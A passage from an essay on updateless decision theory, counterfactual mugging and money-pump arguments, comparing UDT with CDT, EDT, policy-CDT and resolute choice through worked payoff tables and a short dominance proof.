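and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. UDT therefore requires the agent to pay.

CDT and EDT both recommend refusing to pay, as LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* also reports. Handing over $100 now causes nothing good. Paying is evidence that Omega would have paid out on heads, but the agent has seen tails and will receive nothing either way. Both theories therefore value paying at −$100 and refusing at $0.

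Followers of EDT and CDT would both have committed to paying if asked early enough. According to LessWrong's entry on UDT, a follower of EDT would commit at any time before it sees the result, provided that it regards its decision as linked to Omega's prediction. A follower of CDT would commit only before Omega collects the information he needs, for instance by scanning the follower's brain, just as in Newcomb's problem.

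The entry also mentions an exception for agents that think they may be Omega's simulation, the idea Cooper and colleagues applied to Newcomb's problem. Suppose Omega runs the simulation only when the coin lands heads. An agent that hears "tails" then has an even chance of being the simulation, whose payment causes the $10,000 reward. Paying is again worth $4,950, even under CDT, if the agent cares how much money its real counterpart has.

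### Buying a commitment before the toss

Nesov suggests that an agent that knew about the deal in advance could sign a contract with a third party under which it loses $1,000 if it refuses Omega's request. Suppose the third party charges $50 for this, a fee that Nesov does not include.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the contract, then pay Omega | $9,950 | −$150 |
| No contract, refuse Omega | $0 | $0 |
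| No contract, pay Omega | $10,000 | −$100 |

A follower of EDT knows that it would refuse to pay Omega without the contract. It buys the contract because doing so gives it an average of $4,900. A follower of CDT does the same if the offer comes before Omega's scan. However the coin lands, either agent ends up $50 worse off than if it had been willing to pay Omega without a contract.

This is not a money pump by Gustafsson's definition, because the agent's result is not a souring of what it would have had by walking away. An agent that walks away refuses every offer, including Omega's, and ends up with $0, while this agent gets $9,950 on heads. The free alternative is to accept Omega's terms, so it isn't a way of walking away.

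But the verdict depends on which option counts as walking away. *On Money-Pump Arguments*, a blog essay about Gustafsson's book, points out that turning a decision tree upside down makes keeping and swapping change places but leaves the tree formally the same. One can do the same with Omega's offer. Suppose the agent already holds a ticket that pays $10,000 on heads and costs $100 on tails. Before the toss, it can pay $50 to give up its right to return the ticket. If it keeps that right and the coin lands tails, it can return the ticket and owe nothing, but Omega pays nothing on heads if he predicted that the agent would return the ticket after tails.

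Refusing both offers now leads to $10,000 or −$100. A follower of EDT foresees that it would return the ticket after tails, so it pays the $50 and ends up $50 below the walk-away plan however the coin lands. All four of Gustafsson's clauses hold, but the sums are the same as before, so the $50 should count against EDT in both versions or in neither. If it counts, an evidentialist can give the same excuse as for the termite letter, that the agent learns something between the two offers.

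### A guarantee for fixed beliefs

A follower of UDT doesn't buy the contract, because it can get the same protection by paying Omega. A short proof shows why such an agent avoids sure losses in general. Let s be a possible state of the world, P₀(s) its probability by the agent's prior beliefs, and u(s, π) the value of what policy π leads to in that state. If the probabilities are the same whichever policy the agent follows, then

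V(π) = Σ P₀(s) × u(s, π).

Suppose π\* has the highest value, but another available policy π′ would do better in every state. The difference in their values is

V(π′) − V(π\*) = Σ P₀(s) × [u(s, π′) − u(s, π\*)].

Every bracket is positive, so the sum is positive and π′ has a higher value than π\*, which contradicts the assumption that π\* has the highest. If the agent gives every state nonzero probability, the same proof rules out a π′ that is better in some states and worse in none.

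Refusing every offer is itself a policy, so an agent that carries out the best policy cannot end up with a worse version of what it would have had by refusing them all, at least if its actions don't affect which state of the world is actual. The argument also requires that a best policy exist, and Eve had none when Satan offered her endless slices of apple.

The proof covers sure gains too. In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, a symmetric version of Omega's game, he asks for $100 whether the coin lands heads or tails. He then pays $10,000 if he predicts that the agent would have paid on the *other* result. An agent that always pays ends up with $9,900, and one that never pays ends up with nothing. A follower of CDT who hears about the game after the scan refuses whichever way the coin lands, and so forgoes a sure $9,900.

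A follower of EDT may do better in this version. Paying after heads is evidence that it would have paid after tails, just as Beauty's choice in a white room was evidence about her choice in a black one. It will pay if this evidence raises the probability that it would have paid after tails by more than one percentage point.

### States that depend on the policy

The seller's two boxes show how much the guarantee depends on its proviso about states. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a modified theory, policy-CDT, that applies CDT's method to whole policies. On Monday the buyer has four policies to choose from: pay the 20 cents to cancel Tuesday's offer, buy B1, buy B2, or buy nothing. He treats the seller's prediction as fixed, and whatever she predicted, paying the fee is 20 cents worse than buying nothing, so he refuses to pay it. But he still expects to profit from at least one box, so he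 buys it on Tuesday and loses an average of 25 cents.

His purchase is consistent with the proof. Buying B1 loses $1 if the seller predicted it and gains $2 if she didn't, so buying nothing is not better in every state. But her prediction tends to match his policy. If she were never wrong, a buyer of B1 would be certain to lose $1, even though he gains in two of the states in the table of predictions.

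One can repair the calculation by defining the states instead as whether the seller's prediction is right or wrong. She is right with probability 0.75 whatever the buyer does, so buying a box has an average value of 0.75 × −$1 + 0.25 × $2 = −$0.25, and the best policy is to buy nothing.

A causalist can use the same point against UDT in Newcomb's problem. If the states are the possible contents of the opaque box, taking only that box yields $1,000 less than taking both boxes in every state, yet UDT recommends it. UDT's defenders will answer that the contents depend on the agent's policy. The guarantee can't settle this, because the two sides disagree about which states are independent of what the agent does.

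UDT's general formula also allows a prior in which a policy is evidence about something it does not influence. Suppose a gene causes a disease and also makes people less likely to buy a useless $1 pill. An agent whose prior treats its own policy as evidence about the gene might buy the pill. This would be a money pump, because the agent would be $1 poorer whether or not it had the gene. A defender of UDT can say that a sensible prior would link a policy only to things such as predictions of it. That may be right, but it is an additional requirement, and refusing to update on observations does not help an agent meet it.

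Another difficulty for policy-CDT is choosing the point from which to judge policies. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine an agent that decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint. On Friday a predictor scans its brain, and on Saturday it faces Newcomb's problem. If policy-CDT judges policies from the first decision, the agent should take one box, because its policy on Thursday can still influence the scan. Without the peppermint decision, the agent's first decision would come after the scan, so it should take both boxes. They also ask what the theory should recommend if the buyer's wife, who shares his bank account, decides about the Monday fee, and they find no clear answer.

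### Paying for nothing

An agent that follows UDT and pays Omega knows that it will get nothing back. Whether this is a money pump depends on where the decision tree starts. If the tree starts before the toss, the plan to pay leads to $10,000 or −$100, which is not a souring of the $0 from refusing. If it starts after the coin has landed tails, the agent faces one offer, to give away $100 for nothing. It knows the terms and could refuse, so this shorter tree looks like a one-step pump.

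Separability would entitle Gustafsson to use the shorter tree. *On Money-Pump Arguments* rejects separability on the grounds that an agent can succeed in some problems only by giving it up. Gustafsson could reply that handing over $100 for nothing isn't success. Each side relies on a claim the other denies, so we cannot tell from the payment alone which is right.

Schwarz finds this kind of recommendation insane, and gives a less exotic example against functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT. A blackmailer will ruin someone unless they pay $1. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because blackmailers rarely approach people who would refuse. But this person has already received the demand, so they can no longer avoid being blackmailed. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. To design an agent that blackmailers leave alone, he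 would keep CDT and make the agent vengeful.

Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes cases by who benefits. In Agent Simulates Predictor, a variant of Newcomb's problem, the agent can work out the predictor's forecast before choosing. If it uses this knowledge, it takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty, because the predictor foresaw this. If it ignores the knowledge, it takes one box and receives the million. Demski calls such cases "all-upside" because the agent that makes the choice also benefits from it. Omega's request is "mixed-upside" because the $10,000 would have gone only to a possible self for whom the coin landed the other way.

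In the comments, Demski adds that an all-upside policy is a definite improvement, whereas a mixed-upside one is a gamble. Refusing to pay after the termite letter is all-upside. With a perfect predictor, a homeowner who would refuse is no worse off if she has termites and $1,000 better off if she doesn't, whatever the chance of termites. Always paying in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma is also all-upside, since it gains $9,900 however the coin lands. In Nesov's original case, paying is better on heads and worse on tails, so UDT's answer there needs a prior to weigh one against the other.

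### Where the probabilities come from

If the agent's prior probability of tails is t, paying Omega is worth $10,000(1 − t) − $100t, which is positive as long as t is below 100/101, or about 99%. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where a prior of one half comes from, since the agent has only Omega's word that the coin was fair. A follower of UDT uses what Omega says about the coin's fairness but disregards the news that it landed tails. To justify this difference, the agent has to say that its prior already covered offers like this one and gave heads and tails equal weight.

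A commenter on Nesov's post invented a rival predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to agents that would have refused Omega. If No-mega appears with probability p and Omega with probability 1 − p, a policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950(1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000p. The agent should therefore pay only if p is below about 33%. Another commenter, who made Omega's demand a tenth of the prize, put the limit at 9/29, or about 31%.

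Others replied that No-mega is irrelevant once Omega has appeared. But a follower of UDT cannot dismiss No-mega for that reason, because it must consider how likely it thought each predictor was beforehand. An agent that once considered No-mega fairly likely should still refuse Omega.

The prior is even harder to choose when the "coin" is a mathematical fact. A commenter on Demski's post imagines Omega saying that he would have paid $100 if the second prime number were 4, but only to an agent that would otherwise give him $1. An agent that chose its policy before doing any arithmetic might pay, but one that already knew the second prime is 3 would not.

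Demski thinks an agent should refuse to give up $10 in exchange for $1 million in a world that is incredibly unlikely under its own prior, even if Omega considered that world likely. Demski calls an Omega who offers such terms "a cheapskate not worth dealing with". With these sums, the agent should refuse if its prior probability for the other world is below about one in 100,000. For harder questions, such as whether some enormous number is prime, Demski sees no clear line between thinking too little before choosing a policy and thinking too much.

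### A run of tails

If Omega repeats the original offer with a new toss each time, a follower of UDT might pay $100 ten times in a row. That would be bad luck on a very favourable bet, though it looks like the dean's circular trading. It happens in only one series of ten tosses out of 1,024, and Omega loses an average of $4,950 each round, so nobody would make this offer to make money.

Someone could still make money by pretending to be Omega and using a coin with two tails. Suppose the agent's prior gives this a probability of 10%. If the first n − 1 tosses were all tails, paying on the next request is worthwhile when

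0.9 × (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹ × $4,950 > 0.1 × $100.

The left side is the average gain from a fair coin, weighted by the prior probability that the coin is fair and has landed tails n − 1 times. The right side is the weighted loss to a cheat. The condition holds for the first nine requests and fails at the tenth, so the best policy is to stop after paying $900. This loss wouldn't count as a money pump, because the cheat knows something about the coin that the agent doesn't.

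The example also shows that a follower of UDT can learn from experience. Its policy can specify different responses to different series of tosses, so it stops paying when the evidence of cheating becomes strong enough.

### Committing before one knows enough

Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) argues that deciding in advance how to respond to information has a disadvantage when other agents are doing the same. His example is the game of Chicken, in which each of two players can insist on getting their way or back down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that if one player insists and the other backs down, the first gets 3 and the second gets 1. If both insist, each loses 5.

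A player who waits to see what the other does, and backs down if necessary, can be sure of at least 1. But an opponent who foresees this will insist, so a player may prefer to commit to insisting before learning anything about the opponent. If the player thinks the opponent will back down with probability q, this commitment has an expected value of 3q − 5(1 − q), which is more than 1 when q is above 0.75. Two players who each put q at 0.8 will both commit, and both will lose 5.

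Each player followed the best policy by their own prior. Neither broke the guarantee, because insisting would have been better if the other had backed down. The guarantee rules out only policies that are worse in every state, so a player can satisfy it and still do badly by being confidently wrong about which state is likely.

Soto worries that a player could commit after only a few seconds of thought, for fear of discovering something that would weaken their position. He is writing mainly about superintelligent AI systems, which some people expect to avoid conflicts by being updateless. Eliezer Yudkowsky objects in the comments that an updateless agent doesn't need to avoid information, because it responds to what it learns as its past self would have wanted. Soto agrees that such an agent can learn, but argues that agents with different priors will disagree about which information should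 affect their actions, and that no rule can settle this independently of their beliefs.

He also compares agents that keep updating to cautious gamblers, who tend to outlast those who stake everything on the highest average return. But updating agents may lose resources to opponents who exploit their willingness to adapt, and he leaves open which effect is larger. Nobody extracts a fee from the two players in Chicken, so this isn't a money pump, but it may be a more serious practical problem than Omega's request.

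### How UDT differs from resolute choice

A follower of UDT resembles McClennen's resolute agent, which also keeps to a plan that has become unattractive. But a resolute agent must first have adopted a plan, and in Nesov's case the agent hears of the offer only after the toss, so it has no plan to keep. LessWrong's entry describes a follower of UDT as behaving as if it had made every commitment it would have liked to make, including those it never considered.

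UDT also specifies how to evaluate plans, which resolute choice leaves open. The buyer who follows policy-CDT is perfectly resolute but still buys a box on which he will probably lose money.

Gustafsson objected that resolute agents must either act against their present preferences or change them to fit the plan. *On The Independence Axiom* answers this objection in its comments for agents that care about how their wealth grows over a whole series of bets. Such an agent has preferred the same overall course from the beginning, so it never has to overrule or replace a preference. An agent that follows UDT can give the same answer. Before the toss, it ranked paying Omega as the best policy, and seeing tails does not change that ranking.

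If this is right, even the tree that starts after tails is not a money pump, because the agent does not prefer, all things considered, to keep its $100. But the agent then has to care about what happens in a world it knows to be merely possible, and someone who only wants more money has no obvious reason to care about that.

Critics of CDT and EDT usually call their refusal to pay Omega dynamically inconsistent. A commenter on Soto's post disputes this, arguing that an agent that predicts its refusal and plans around it never abandons a plan, and so is consistent in the usual philosophical sense. Wei Dai answers that such an agent has a different fault, which is that before learning how the coin landed, it would replace its decision theory with one that pays, if it could. An agent that first considers the matter after tails would have no such reason to switch, so this standard favours UDT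 only if applied before the toss.

### Violating independence without paying for it

UDT's rejection of separability also weakens the money-pump argument for independence, the axiom that Allais's preferences violate. *On Money-Pump Arguments* cites a counterexample by Scott Garrabrant, who writes about decision theory on LessWrong. Alice and Bob are a married couple who choose as a single agent where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. There is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job in California, and if he does, they will move there. With invented values, their preferences could look like this:

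| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Bob | 1 | 6 | 10 |

To be fair to both, the couple multiplies Alice's average by Bob's. Between Atlanta and Boston alone, they choose Boston, because 4 × 6 = 24 is more than 10 × 1 = 10. But they also have to plan for Bob not getting the job.

| Plan | Alice's average | Bob's average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 5.2 | 8.2 | 42.64 |
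| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 4.0 | 9.2 | 36.80 |

They now prefer the plan with Atlanta, because Bob already has a good chance of getting what he wants. Adding the same 80% chance of California to both cities reversed their preference, which violates independence.

Suppose the job falls through and a trader offers to swap Atlanta for Boston for a small fee. A couple that considers only what is still possible would accept. If they had foreseen this, they would have paid earlier to prevent it. An updateless couple would refuse, because Atlanta was Alice's share of a bargain that gave Bob a chance at California.

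A cleverer trader would do no better. The proof of the guarantee used expected value only to show that a policy that is better in every state ranks higher. The couple's rule also ranks such a policy higher, since a fee that makes both of them worse off in every state lowers both averages. An agent is safe from money pumps if it ranks whole policies in a way that puts a policy above any that is worse in every state, has a best policy and carries it out, provided that the states don't depend on its policy.

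This helps less with circular preferences. The professorship candidate ranks the three contracts in a circle, so none of their plans is best. They could rule out any plan that ends in paying a fee for A, but they would need another reason to choose A over C.

Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue that, under general conditions, a money pump can exploit anyone who avoids bets with unknown odds, as many people do with Ellsberg's urn. Their argument improves on earlier pumps by not assuming that a rational agent expects to choose rationally after making an irrational choice, which critics had attacked. But an agent that ranks whole policies and meets the other conditions of the guarantee is safe from money pumps even if it avoids bets with unknown odds. The conditions of their argument must therefore exclude such an agent, and a follower of UDT will ask what justifies excluding it.

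In a 2022 comment quoted in *On The Independence Axiom*, Garrabrant draws the more radical conclusion that expected utility is itself a mistake, because every argument for it that he knows assumes that agents stop caring about possible worlds once their observations rule them out. UDT rejects that assumption but still ranks policies by their expected value. Wei Dai replied that doubts about independence had helped lead to UDT in 2009, and that the original post treated expected utility as a "temporary placeholder" for dealing with mathematical uncertainty.

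A commenter on Demski's post suggests justifying the average with Savage's theorem, which can apply to policies as well as to single acts. But Savage's axioms include a version of independence, so this assumes the principle that the couple violates. Someone who accepts UDT and wants to keep its formula has to defend independence for whole policies without appealing to the threat of a money pump.
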